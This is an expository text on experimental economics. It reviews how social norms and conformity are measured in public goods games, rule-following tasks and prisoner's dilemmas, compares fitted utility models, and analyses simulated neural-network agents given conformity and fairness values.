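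Someone who would give 10 tokens regardless of what others did or thought is following a personal standard, not a social norm in this sense. Someone who gives because others give, and does not care whether anyone approves, is following a custom.

Economists often use a simpler definition. For Fehr and Schurtenberger, a norm is a commonly known standard based on widely shared views about how people ought to behave, whether or not they behave that way. The two definitions make different predictions when people praise generosity but expect little of it. *The influence of empirical and normative expectations on cooperation* (Kölle and Quercia, 2021) gives the example of taxes. Most people agree that everybody ought to pay, but not everybody does, and telling people how many others pay has changed how many of them pay.

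### Paying people to guess the common view

If a researcher asks people what is right, they may report their private opinions or say whatever makes them look good. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) instead have participants guess how others will answer. Participants read about a choice that somebody else faces, rate how socially appropriate each option is, and earn money by giving the same rating as others.

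Kölle and Quercia used a version with six grades, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", scored −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Suppose ten people rate giving 5 tokens when the others average 10. Three choose the lowest grade, four the second, two the third and one the fourth. The second grade is the most common answer, so the four people who chose it can win the prize. The option's rating is the average score:

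(3 × −1 + 4 × −0.6 + 2 × −0.2 + 1 × 0.2) / 10 = −0.56.

The person who chose "somewhat appropriate" may sincerely think 5 tokens is decent, but he would have done better to guess what the other nine would say.

Raters could earn the payment without thinking about norms if they all ticked the same grade for everything. Krupka and Weber rely on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who need to coordinate without talking pick whatever stands out. When raters are asked how appropriate an action is, the shared view of its appropriateness should stand out. But if the action is giving 10 while others give 10, the repeated number also stands out, which could inflate the rating for matching.

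The rating then enters a utility function:

U = V(own payoff) + γ × N(action).

Here V is the value of the money, N is the rating of the action and γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. Krupka and Weber tested this on dictator games, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Small changes in how experimenters present the choice alter how much people share even when the possible payoffs stay the same, which a fairness model based only on payoffs cannot explain. One group's ratings accounted for most of the changes in other people's choices, and across experiments people gave up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

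### What people approve of in the public goods game

Kölle and Quercia applied the method to conditional cooperation in two studies with 243 participants from the University of Cologne's student pool. In the first, 64 people played a game in groups of four, with 20 tokens and a return of 0.5, and filled in the usual contribution table. Of these, 72 percent were conditional cooperators and 19 percent free riders. In the second study, 179 others rated the possible contributions and guessed what the players had done. About half rated contributions when the others' average was known, and the rest when it was not.

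| Contribution | Others give 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.66 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.91 | −0.79 |
| 5 | −0.07 | 0.86 | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| 10 | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | −0.28 | −0.57 | 0.28 |
| 15 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.18 | 0.55 |
| 20 | −0.54 | −0.51 | −0.42 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Matching the others' contribution got the highest rating at every level, even when the others gave nothing. Giving everything to a group of free riders was rated −0.54, so the raters did not think people ought to be altruists. But they were harder on stinginess than on generosity. Giving two tokens less than the others was enough to get a negative average rating, while people who gave more got one only at about five tokens above.

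Kölle and Quercia then estimated how much the players cared about money and about the ratings, assuming that people usually but not always choose the better option. One rating point was worth about 6.7 tokens to the players. When the others average 10, matching them instead of giving nothing costs 5 tokens and raises the rating by 1.72 points, which is worth 11.5 tokens. Adding the ratings to a purely selfish model greatly improved its fit.

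A single weight for everybody still leaves much of the behavior unexplained. Those estimates imply that a player has about a 3 percent chance of giving nothing when the others average 10, but 19 percent of the players gave nothing on every line. If people differ in γ, the same ratings produce several of the familiar types. Someone who values a point of rating at less than 1.6 tokens gives nothing, and someone who values it at 5.5 or more matches the others at every average. Someone in between, at 4 tokens, produces a crude version of the hump, matching averages of 5 and 10 but giving nothing at 15 or 20, where matching costs more than the better rating is worth to them.

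The ratings cannot explain why someone would give slightly less than the others. When the others average 10 tokens, giving 9 instead of 10 saves half a token but cuts the rating from 0.89 to 0.15. Anyone who cares enough about the rating to give 9 would give 10. The quadratic penalty, which Fehr and Schurtenberger also use, predicts partial matching only because it barely penalizes small shortfalls, whereas these raters penalized them heavily. Small shortfalls would have to come from mistakes or from differences in what people think the norm is.

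When the others' contributions were unknown, raters thought it most appropriate to give all 20 tokens, but expected players to give 10.3 on average, and the players gave 9.6. The ratings did not predict individual choices. Kölle and Quercia see this as support for Bicchieri, since people seem to ignore a norm that they expect others to ignore. The test is weak, because it had only 64 players and their choices varied widely, with 22 percent giving nothing and 25 percent giving everything. A simpler reading is that players follow the norm of matching and apply it to their guess of what the others will give. A player who expects 10 from the others then gives 10, even though a rater without a figure to match rates 20 as most appropriate.

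Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Variance, norms and cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tested whether the spread of others' contributions matters when the average stays the same. They showed 120 students in China three sets of groupmates' contributions, each averaging 10 tokens: 10, 10 and 10; 5, 8 and 17; and 0, 11 and 19. Giving 10 was rated the most appropriate choice in all three cases. But among students who gave anything, contributions fell from 9.1 to 7.3 to 5.8 as the spread widened. Inequality-averse players in Fehr and Schmidt's model would give at most 10, 5 and 0, so in the two uneven cases the students gave more than the model predicts but less than the norm. Bardsley and Sausgruber found no such effect of spread in Amsterdam.

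### Copying others and obeying a rule to match them

A person may match her group's contributions because she copies what others do or because she accepts a rule that says to match. Both motives produce the same contribution table but different behavior in other situations. Suppose Ann copies others and Ben follows a rule to contribute as much as the rest of his group. Ann will drift toward the contributions of a second group whose pool is unrelated to hers, and she will stop matching when she learns that a computer picked the numbers. Ben will ignore the second group, and he will keep matching the computer's numbers if he thinks the rule covers them.

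The Amsterdam participants did follow a second group, so some copying exists.

The distinction also complicates Bicchieri's first condition, that most others follow the rule. If the rule is to match what others give, a group whose members all give nothing follows it perfectly. The Cologne raters agreed, and rated giving nothing to people who give nothing at 0.78. So a group in which cooperation has collapsed may consist entirely of people who respect the norm, and persuading them to respect it more would not bring cooperation back. They would need a reason to expect more from one another. According to Fehr and Schurtenberger, letting players talk helps because they promise to cooperate, and the promises raise expectations.

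Onlookers also judge free riding by what the other player did. In one experiment that Fehr and Schurtenberger describe, onlookers could pay to fine players in a prisoner's dilemma. When one player defected on a cooperator, 46 percent of onlookers fined the defector. When both defected, 21 percent imposed a fine, and when both cooperated, 4 percent did.

However, there is little sign that people see punishing as a duty. Fehr and Schurtenberger cite evidence that people approve no more of those who punish free riders than of those who don't, and that the heaviest punishers will pay to keep their punishing secret. So a conformity model cannot easily explain punishment by adding a norm that requires it.

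### A costly rule that affects nobody

In a public goods game, obeying a rule to match others' contributions also changes what other people earn. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a task in which participants' choices affected only their own earnings. The 14,034 online participants were mostly Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant, alone and anonymous, moved a circle across the screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units, worth one dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds.

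The instructions said that the fastest route earned the most and that the rule was to wait for green. Nothing happened to people who broke the rule, and nobody else gained or lost by it. Still, 70 percent waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about what they would earn either way, 58 percent waited, so inattention explains some of the obedience but not most of it. In an abstract version without a traffic light, 60 percent followed the rule, and the same share did so in a laboratory in Nottingham. Obeying cost participants 48 percent of what they could have earned, compared with the 28 percent that people typically give away in dictator games.

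Among people who had never done the task, nearly 80 percent rated waiting as very socially appropriate, and the median guess was that 60 percent would wait. An arbitrary rule is enough to create both expectations in Bicchieri's account.

To see whose choices depended on those expectations, Gächter and colleagues adapted the contribution table. One group of 159 participants said whether they would wait if 0–20 percent of others did, if 21–40 percent did, and so on up to 81–100 percent. Another 158 answered the same question, but for the share of others who disapproved of breaking the rule.

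| Response | When others' behaviour varies | When others' disapproval varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the rule | 20% | 19% |
| Never follow it | 34% | 29% |
| Follow it once the share is high enough | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

After adding a later replication, Gächter and colleagues estimated that about 23 percent of people follow rules unconditionally and about 30 percent conditionally. Together these shares come close to the 55 percent who waited in that replication. The conditional followers behave much like conditional cooperators, although the task offers no payoffs to equalise and no kindness to return. People therefore need not be fair-minded or reciprocal to do more of something costly when others do it. They may have other reasons as well in a public goods game, where the share of conditional types is usually much larger.

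In a further experiment, participants saw the recorded moves of one to six earlier players. Seeing everyone obey the rule had no detectable effect on compliance, but in groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced it by about eight percentage points. When all six earlier players broke the rule, 55 percent of participants still waited, compared with 77 percent of those who saw no earlier players.

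Gächter and colleagues also gave people an altruistic reason to wait. Breaking the rule now cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and compliance rose from 55 to 61 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance of losing all earnings for breaking the rule barely changed compliance, while a 90 percent chance raised it to 78 percent. Comparing the donation's six-point effect with the 55 percent who obeyed without a donation at stake understates the influence of altruism relative to the rule, because people who already wait because of the rule cannot show that they would also have waited for the charity.

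### Rule-followers in a public goods game

The traffic light comes from *Norms Make Preferences Social* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2015), which used it to test whether obedient people are also cooperative. In their version, a stick figure walked past five red lights, and waiting at all of them cost €2 out of a possible €6. When the instructions included the rule, 62.5 percent of participants waited every time, compared with 12.5 percent when the instructions mentioned only that each light would turn green after five seconds. Those who waited without being given the rule had evidently brought the habit from the street. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaced the lights with an abstract choice and found similar behaviour in five countries.

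After the traffic-light task, 72 of the participants played ten rounds of a public goods game. The experimenters divided them into sets of eight and, without telling them, put the four who had waited longest in one group and the other four in another. Both kinds of group began by giving 58 percent of their tokens. By the last round, the rule-followers gave 64 percent and the rule-breakers 29 percent. In groups formed at random, giving fell from 60 percent to a little over 40 percent.

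People who waited at red lights did not give more in the random groups, so they do not seem to be simply more generous. They did respond more to what others had given. A person who waited the full 25 seconds gave an estimated increase of about 0.2 tokens for each extra token the others had averaged in the previous round, while a person who did not wait at all hardly responded. This difference is only marginally significant. The contrast between the sorted groups is clearer, but it rests on nine groups of each kind.

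Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also collected ratings, from people who had not played, and the results differ from those in Cologne. Raters who knew what the others had given in the previous round considered high contributions appropriate however little the others had given, but they became more tolerant of selfish choices as the others gave less. This is closer to a duty to give that is relaxed for people whose groups give little. Repetition may explain the difference, since a generous player in a repeated game can still hope to revive cooperation.

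### Changing expectations over thirty days

A table that lists only what others contribute cannot show whether people respond to others' behaviour or to their approval. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari et al., 2021) varied the two separately. The 286 participants in Spain made one decision a day for 28 days, in groups of six that changed daily. Each person received 100 points a day and could put some into a common pot. If the group put in at least 300, everyone kept their remaining points. Otherwise, they lost them with a probability of 90 percent in one half of the experiment and 60 percent in the other.

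On eight of the days, participants also said what they would pay in under four combinations of others' behaviour and opinions. Their average answers were:

| | Most of the group pay in under 50 | Most pay in 50 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most think everyone should pay in under 50 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| Most think everyone should pay in 50 or more | 48.7 | 51.7 |

Other people's approval alone raised payments by 15 points, and their behaviour alone raised them by 10. The response to approval is the better evidence of conformity, because other people's payments affect earnings and their opinions do not. Szekely and colleagues sorted participants by these answers and found that 12 percent responded mainly to what others did, 14 percent mainly to what others approved of, and 11 percent to both. Another 37 percent responded to neither, and the remaining 26 percent or so paid in less when others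 paid in more.

Szekely and colleagues also tracked norms over time, scoring a norm as strong when group members agreed about it, predicted one another correctly and accepted only a narrow range of behaviour. The score averaged 0.80 under high risk and 0.72 under low risk, compared with 0.42 for random answers. People who moved from low to high risk immediately raised their payments to the level of those who had started under high risk. People who moved from high to low risk lowered theirs slowly, by about a third of a point a day. Szekely and colleagues conclude that higher risk strengthens norms and that strong norms persist after the risk falls.

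Self-interest can explain much of that pattern. If the other five pay in 50 each, Ann keeps 50 points by doing the same. If she pays in nothing, the group misses its target and she can expect to keep 10 points under high risk or 40 under low risk. Paying in 50 is therefore her best choice at both risk levels as long as she expects the others to do it, and she gains more from it when the risk is high. The slow decline shows that expectations persist, but a selfish player whose expectations persisted would also have kept paying.

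### Do stated norms only justify choices?

A free rider has a reason to say that keeping his tokens is fine. Krupka and Weber, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, and Kölle and Quercia avoided this problem by collecting ratings from people who had not made the choices. Wang and colleagues, in their study of spread, had the same students choose first and rate afterwards. When everyone else gave 10, free riders rated giving nothing at −0.19 and cooperators rated it at −0.61, so some excuse-making is likely. But free riders also rated matching at 0.58, against 0.79 among cooperators, so most of them seem to have known the norm and broken it.

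In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) asked dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties to rate the options in a dictator game, and the ratings were stable across the three roles. This may be because raters were paid for guessing the common answer, so a self-serving rating could lose them money.

However, using separate raters does not make the norm independent of behaviour. Gächter and colleagues found that seeing others run the red light made running it seem less inappropriate. If people work out what is acceptable from what is common, their ratings partly reflect the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

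Fairness is harder to rule out. The Cologne raters may have approved of matching because it leaves everybody with equal earnings. A player who only wants equal earnings would then choose the highly rated options and appear in the estimates to respect a norm. Krupka and Weber could avoid this problem in dictator games because the ratings changed while the payoffs stayed the same. A similar approach here would be to collect ratings for the game with unequal returns described earlier.

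Fehr and Schurtenberger would not expect a clean separation even then. In their view, a society's norms define what counts as fair, and people comply with those norms partly because they want fairness.

### An experimenter's rule and a group's norm

People who wait at the light are obeying the experimenter. Researchers usually call such obedience a demand effect and treat it as a nuisance. Gächter and colleagues reply that rules are demands, so this effect is what their experiments are meant to study. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov add that caring about an experimenter's wishes already shows sensitivity to norms.

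This is a fair defence of the task as a measure of respect for stated rules. But nobody states a rule in a public goods game, so players have to work out what their group expects. The sorted groups are the best evidence that following stated rules is connected to meeting a group's expectations, since obedience to the experimenter predicted which groups would keep cooperating.

Other evidence suggests that they differ. If people treated the experimenter's rule as their group's norm, their own group's conduct should influence them more than outsiders' conduct. *Group identity and peer effects in rule‐following* (2025) reports a test in which 7,033 online participants were told to take one of two branches in a Y-shaped maze, although the rule was costly to follow. Seeing others break the rule made people more likely to break it, and it made no difference whether the rule-breakers belonged to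 their own group. The researchers had expected a difference because earlier studies of honesty and cooperation had found one. Group labels may mean little to strangers online, but if the result holds, obeying an experimenter is a poor measure of conformity to a group. The share of people who follow a pointless rule unconditionally, 23 percent, would then be weak evidence of how many match contributions because their group expects it.

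## Fitting rival utility functions to the same choices

Kölle and Quercia found that adding norm ratings to a purely selfish model made it fit people's contributions much better. This is weak evidence for norms in particular, because adding inequality aversion or reciprocity would have improved the fit too. A harder test is to fit several utility functions to the same choices, using the best parameter values for each, and compare the results.

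Each function also needs an error term, because people often don't choose the option it ranks highest. Researchers often use a logit rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(U/μ). People almost always choose the option with the highest utility when μ is close to zero, and choose more or less at random when μ is very large.

### Altruism, warm glow and error

In the standard public goods game, each token Ann contributes pays her and each of her groupmates the same amount. Raising that amount makes giving cheaper for her and more useful to them. If she then gives more, she may care about the others, or she may make bigger mistakes when mistakes cost less.

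Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, separated the motives by changing the private cost of giving from round to round. An early version, *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (1993), describes the design. Players were in groups of four, and each token put in the pool paid every member V points, where V was 3, 6, 10 or 15. Every round, each player drew a new random number from 1 to 20 that set the value of keeping a token.

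Suppose giving a token brings Ann a warm glow worth 2 points. She gives whenever keeping the token is worth less than V + 2, so her limit is 5 when V is 3 and 17 when V is 15. If she is instead an altruist who values a groupmate's point at a tenth of her own, each token she gives is worth an extra 0.3V to her. Her limits are then 3.9 and 19.5, because altruism raises the limit by a fixed percentage rather than a fixed amount.

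Palfrey and Prisbrey rejected altruism, and the warm glow they found was small on average. In the early version, the best single rule misclassified 12.5 percent of decisions. That rule was to give if keeping the token was worth less than 1.1 times V, which is barely more generous than the selfish rule. In a companion study, *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, they concluded that random variation among people who are on average neither altruistic nor spiteful could explain many earlier findings.

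Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, came to a different view after varying the benefit to others separately from the cost to the giver. Their 32 American students divided 25 tokens in each of ten games, without feedback, and a die determined which game counted for pay. A student earned 5 cents for each token she kept. For each token she gave, she got back 2 or 4 cents, and each other player in her group of two or four received between 2 and 12 cents. Average giving ranged from 4.9 to 14.5 tokens.

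They compared functions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable a function makes the observed choices. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. Altruism scored −1011.3 and warm glow −1020.2. A function combining the two scored −1010.4, hardly better than altruism alone, and its warm-glow term was indistinguishable from zero. The estimated altruism weight was 0.10, so a typical student would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt's formula fit badly because students seemed to like it when others got further ahead of them.

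This is a more direct test of altruism than Palfrey and Prisbrey's, but the error term accounts for much of the predicted giving. In one game, giving a token cost Ann 1 cent and paid three others 2 cents each. With a weight of 0.10, their 6 cents are worth 0.6 cents to her, so she should give nothing. But the fitted function predicts 11.3 tokens, close to the 10.7 that students gave. The estimate of μ is 19 cents, which is so large compared with a loss of 0.4 cents per token that the model predicts she chooses almost at random. Purely random choices would average 12.5 tokens. In seven of the ten games, a weight of 0.10 is too low to justify giving anything.

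This comparison also cannot explain conditional cooperation, because students did not know what anyone else had given. An altruist with a constant weight would have ignored that information anyway.

### Six functions in one prisoner's dilemma

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, compared utility functions using choices that did depend on another player's choice. Ben decides whether to cooperate, and Ann sees his choice before making her own. Each earns 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 5. The 96 students in Zurich chose for both roles, giving a reply to each of Ben's possible moves. They also estimated how often others would cooperate in reply. As Ann, 36 cooperated only if Ben had, 45 always defected, 9 always cooperated and 6 did the opposite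 of Ben.

The six functions were self-interest, altruism, inequality aversion and three others:

- Conditional welfare puts a positive weight on the other player's payoff, and the weight can be larger when one is ahead.
- Reciprocity is the same function, except that the weight can fall, or even turn negative, if the other player has defected.
- Kantian morality, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, puts some weight on the payoff one would get if the other player used one's own strategy. It turns something like Sugden's rule of unconditional commitment into one motive among others.

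Altruism cannot explain the choices of any conditional cooperator. If Ben has cooperated, Ann gives up 20 points by cooperating and he gains 25, so she must put a weight of at least 0.8 on his payoff. If he has defected, she gives up 5 and he gains 40, so a weight of 0.125 is enough. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate in the first case would therefore also cooperate in the second, where a conditional cooperator defects.

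The simplest measure of success is the hit rate, the share of students whose choices were all optimal under the function, given their beliefs about others. But a function can have a high hit rate just because it allows almost any choice. Miettinen and colleagues therefore calculated a corrected score, which subtracts from the hit rate the share of possible outcomes that the function allows. They also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower values are better. The BIC falls as the function makes the observed choices more probable and rises with each added parameter.

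| Function | Hit rate | Corrected score | BIC, one set of parameters for everyone | BIC, separate parameters for four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 393 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 398 | 323 |
| Inequality aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 361 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 82% | 0.26 | 371 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 377 | 218 |
| Kantian morality | 83% | 0.33 | 398 | 289 |

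The ranking of the models depends on the measure. Kantian morality ties for the best hit rate and has the best corrected score. But if everyone must share the same parameters, its best-fitting weight is zero and it does no better than self-interest. Inequality aversion performs best in that case, and conditional welfare performs best when each group has its own parameters.

Those groups also weaken the comparison. Miettinen and colleagues sorted students by how they replied to Ben, then fitted each function to the same replies. For the hit rates, they also sorted students by their opening move. They had only one game, so they could not check whether the fitted functions predicted anything new.

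Inequality aversion and conditional welfare are mathematically the same function. The gap between them also comes from the limits theorists put on the parameters. Fehr and Schmidt rule out valuing the other player's payoff when one is behind, while conditional welfare allows it. Without any limits, each would account for 95 percent of the students.

### Kantian morality in eighteen games

van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, collected enough choices per person to test predictions. They had 136 students in Tilburg play 18 two-player games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. In a trust game, Ben can invest money that Ann then either shares or keeps. In an ultimatum game, he proposes a division that she can reject, at a cost to both. Students chose for both roles and stated their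 beliefs. The main results cover the 112 whose choices gave reasonable estimates.

A trust game shows how Kantian morality differs from other motives. If Ben doesn't invest, both players get 30 points. If he does, Ann can keep 90 and leave him 10, or share equally, which gives each of them 50 in one version of the game and 70 in another. Suppose Ben is sure she will keep the 90. If he is driven by fairness, altruism or reciprocity, the size of the equal share doesn't matter to him, because he doesn't expect her to share. But if he has some Kantian morality and would share in Ann's place, he is more willing to invest when the equal share is 70, because he also considers what would happen if Ann acted as he would.

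The Kantian motive can produce conditional cooperation without any concern for the other player's payoff. If the Kantian weight is 0.2 and all other social motives are absent, the predicted strategy in four of the six prisoner's dilemmas is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's move.

When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted students into two types, 62 percent disliked both being ahead and being behind, and 38 percent disliked only being behind. Both types had a Kantian weight of about 0.1. Adding a Kantian or a reciprocity term to the inequality terms improved the fit, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Van Leeuwen and Alger then estimated each student's parameters from 17 games and predicted the student's choice in the eighteenth.

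| Terms in the function | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| None (random choice) | 20.8% |
| Self-interest only | 48.8% |
| Inequality | 55.2% |
| Inequality and Kantian morality | 55.5% |
| Inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of them | 58.8% |

Adding a term for Kantian morality improved the fit to choices already made but hardly improved predictions of new ones. Adding a reciprocity term improved predictions more, though it is unclear what that term measured. In the two-type version, its estimates had the wrong sign for about two fifths of students, who seemed to mind being behind less after the other player had treated them badly.

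The results also depend on assumptions about the value of money. Van Leeuwen and Alger first treated every point as equally valuable. When they assumed that each extra point is worth less than the one before, the average Kantian weight doubled to 0.2, and in the versions with one or two types, functions with a Kantian term predicted new games substantially better than those without one. Under this assumption, some students appeared to enjoy being ahead. With three types, the new assumption improved the fit more than adding reciprocity had.

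### Right on average and wrong about individuals

In *Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Wunder, Suri and Watts looked for the rule that best predicts what people do next, ignoring their motives. They used data from more than 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who played almost a hundred games. Each game had 24 players in a network, and each player shared a pool with five neighbours. Each player received 10 points a round for ten rounds. In some games, four of the players were computers that always gave 10 points or always gave nothing.

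One of the rules had three parameters: a weight on the player's own last contribution, a weight on the neighbours' last average, and a discount that reduces the neighbours' weight as the end approaches. With separate parameters for each player, its curves of average giving were hard to tell apart from the real ones.

The rule failed to predict the spread of contributions. Most people gave either 10 or nothing, and as the game went on, more of them switched from 10 to nothing. The rule instead had generous players reduce their gifts gradually, so its predictions clustered in the middle of the range, where there were few actual contributions. Wunder and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found an average of 1.83.

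They repaired the rule by turning its prediction into a probability. Suppose Ann gave 10 last round, her neighbours averaged 6, and her weights are 0.5 on her own contribution and 0.4 on theirs. Without the discount, the original rule predicts that she will give 5 + 2.4 = 7.4. Under the new rule, she has a 74 percent chance of giving 10 again and otherwise gives nothing. She still gives 7.4 on average, but never that exact amount. The full version adds a small chance of a random amount from 1 to 10, with an adjustment to keep the average the same. The divergence fell to 0.48.

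Most of that improvement came from allowing sudden changes in contributions. A model in which players repeated their last contribution, quit or chose a random amount with fixed probabilities, whatever their neighbours did, scored 0.59, so attention to neighbours reduced the divergence by only another 0.11. In a harder test, Wunder and colleagues fitted the models to games without computer players and then predicted other games, including later ones with largely new players. The model with neighbours scored 0.17 and the one without them 0.24. A model of gradual learning from payoffs did much worse in both tests, at 1.12 and 0.77, which counts against the idea that payoff-based learning alone drives the decline.

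The quadratic conformity penalty has the same flaw as the original three-parameter rule. If the others' average falls from 10 to 8, a conformist with k = 0.2 goes from 7 tokens to 5. A model made up of such conformists, with different values of k, could reproduce the average decline in giving while describing hardly any of the people whose giving was averaged.

### Where conformity would have placed

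None of these comparisons included a conformity term. Wunder and colleagues' weight on neighbours' contributions comes closest, but fair-minded or reciprocal players would also give weight to them.

In the Zurich prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs differ by 45 points when their choices differ and are equal when their choices match. A conformist who loses K points of utility whenever she and her partner choose differently therefore behaves exactly like an inequality-averse player with α and β both equal to K/45. When Miettinen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, the best-fitting values of α and β were both 0.40. A conformity model with K = 18 would have predicted the same choice probabilities with one parameter instead of two, so it would have had a lower BIC than inequality aversion.

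In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments person by person. They found support for inequality aversion and little for reciprocity, altruism or warm glow. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because if the players had equal endowments and equal returns, as is usual, it supports conformity just as well.

Leaving conformity out of a model can also put people in the wrong category. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025), groups of five decided one after another, and some players saw what the two players before them had done without knowing their own place in the order. Most subjects were free riders. About 30 percent fitted a strategy of cooperating unless they saw a defection, which can be rational even for a selfish player who hopes to influence those after her. Someone who copies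 the people before her would often do the same, but the classification had no category for such players.

A fair comparison has to give the conformity model and its rivals the same flexibility. If a conformist may have a personal standard of 10 tokens, an inequality-averse player should have one too. But the two models would then fit choices in a symmetric game equally well, so telling them apart requires games with unequal endowments or returns. The 18 Tilburg games are of limited use here. In the trust and ultimatum games, the two players face different options, so neither can copy the other, and a researcher would have to measure what people consider appropriate in each role.

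The best test would be to estimate each person's conformity weight in a game with equal returns, then predict that person's choices when returns are unequal, where conformity and fairness lead to very different contributions. The predictions also need checking against both individual choices and group averages, because a function can fit one without fitting the other. When Goeree and colleagues gave each student a separate altruism weight, their function described individual choices better but the ten averages worse.

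## Simulated agents with altruism, fairness and conformity values

Researchers can fit motives to people's choices, or they can give motives to simulated agents, let the agents learn to play, and see whether they behave like people. Jäger and Reisinger (2022) took the second approach in *Can we replicate real human behaviour using artificial neural networks?*, using four motives, one of which they call conformity. Their conformist agents cooperate conditionally without any altruism. But the formula for conformity can be solved by hand, and the solution shows that this conformity is a dislike of unequal payoffs.

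### Four values in one formula

Their agents play the Zurich game with 20 tokens each, except that the pool grows by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.6, so each token in it pays every member 0.35. If Ann is one of these agents, gives g, and the other three give m on average, then

Ann's payoff = 20 − 0.65g + 1.05m

others' average payoff = 20 + 0.05m + 0.35g.

The model divides both numbers by the maximum possible payoff. Call the results p for Ann and q for the others. Ann's character consists of four values between 0 and 1:

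- Self-interest (si) is the payoff she wants for herself. Falling short costs her max(0, si − p).
- Altruism (al) is the payoff she wants the others to have. Their falling short costs her max(0, al − q).
- Conformity (co) is the lowest ratio she accepts between the smaller and the larger of p and q. A lower ratio costs her max(0, co − ratio).
- Fairness (fa) divides a reward between equality and her own money: reward = fa × (1 − Gini) + (1 − fa) × p. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when all four players earn the same.

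The full utility function is

U = −10 × (self-interest cost + altruism cost + conformity cost) + reward.

Because shortfalls are multiplied by 10, the largest possible reward, 1, makes up for a shortfall of only 0.1. Ann therefore tries to meet her targets first and uses any remaining freedom to earn more.

Every term in the formula is a payoff or a comparison of payoffs, so Ann cares what the others give only because it affects what everybody earns, and she does not care what they approve of.

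### Learning from random play

Ann does not know this formula. At first, all the agents contribute random amounts, and each one records its contribution, the others' average contribution and the utility it received. Each agent then trains its own neural network, with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, to predict the utility of every possible contribution. After training, Ann fills in a contribution schedule by choosing the amount with the highest predicted utility for each average contribution by the others.

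Jäger and Reisinger stop training when the predictions are 99 percent accurate, reasoning that people don't know their own preferences exactly either. They report similar results for any threshold from 95 to 99.9 percent.

Random play can produce every situation, but some occur only rarely. If each of the three other players picks a whole number from 0 to 20 with equal probability, their average is 19 or more in about one round out of 460. The ends of an agent's schedule are therefore based on far fewer examples than the middle.

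It also means the others never do anything Ann could conform to. Jäger and Reisinger's conformist would count as inequality-averse under the Prague experiment's method, because it responds to contributions that nobody chose.

### Conformity as a ratio of payoffs

To get conditional cooperation, Jäger and Reisinger set conformity to 0.8, so Ann accepts a gap of up to 20 percent between her payoff and the others' average. Suppose the other three values are zero. If she gives less than the others she is richer than they are, and the gap is acceptable as long as

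20 + 0.05m + 0.35g ≥ 0.8 × (20 − 0.65g + 1.05m).

Solving for g gives the least she can contribute without incurring a cost:

g = (0.79m − 4) / 0.87.

This is zero when the others average 5, about 4.5 when they average 10 and about 13.6 when they average 20. She can also give more than the others, up to about 15 tokens at an average of 10, before her own payoff falls too far below theirs. All contributions between these limits satisfy her conformity value equally well. She chooses the lowest because the reward term still gives her a little utility for her own money.

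The schedule rises with what the others give but stays below it, as the schedules of most human conditional cooperators do. Ann gives about 5 tokens less than the others when they average 5, and 6.4 less when they average 20. The gap grows because 20 percent of a larger payoff is more tokens.

When endowments are equal, payoffs in this game are equal exactly when contributions are, so a rule about payoffs can look like conformity. The two differ when endowments are unequal. If the other players have 20 tokens each and give 8, Ann has to give at least 2.7 tokens to keep payoffs within 20 percent of each other when she also has 20. When she has 30, she has to give 11.9, more than four times as much. With the same increase in endowment, someone copying the number of tokens others give would not change her contribution, and someone copying the percentage would raise it by half, to 4.

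The trained networks do not follow the formula exactly. Jäger and Reisinger compared four networks, all with conformity set to 0.8, with four agents that used ordinary reinforcement learning and could work out the consequences of each action. The reinforcement learning agents all gave the minimum, while the networks gave various larger amounts. Jäger and Reisinger describe the networks' behavior as a form of risk aversion and consider it more realistic.

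There is probably a simpler explanation than a dislike of risk for why Ann gives more than the minimum. When the others average 10, giving one token too few lowers her utility by roughly twenty times as much as keeping that token raises it. Her true utility therefore has a sharp peak at 4.5 tokens, falling steeply below that point and gently above it. A network that slightly blurs this peak will predict that it lies a little above 4.5 tokens.

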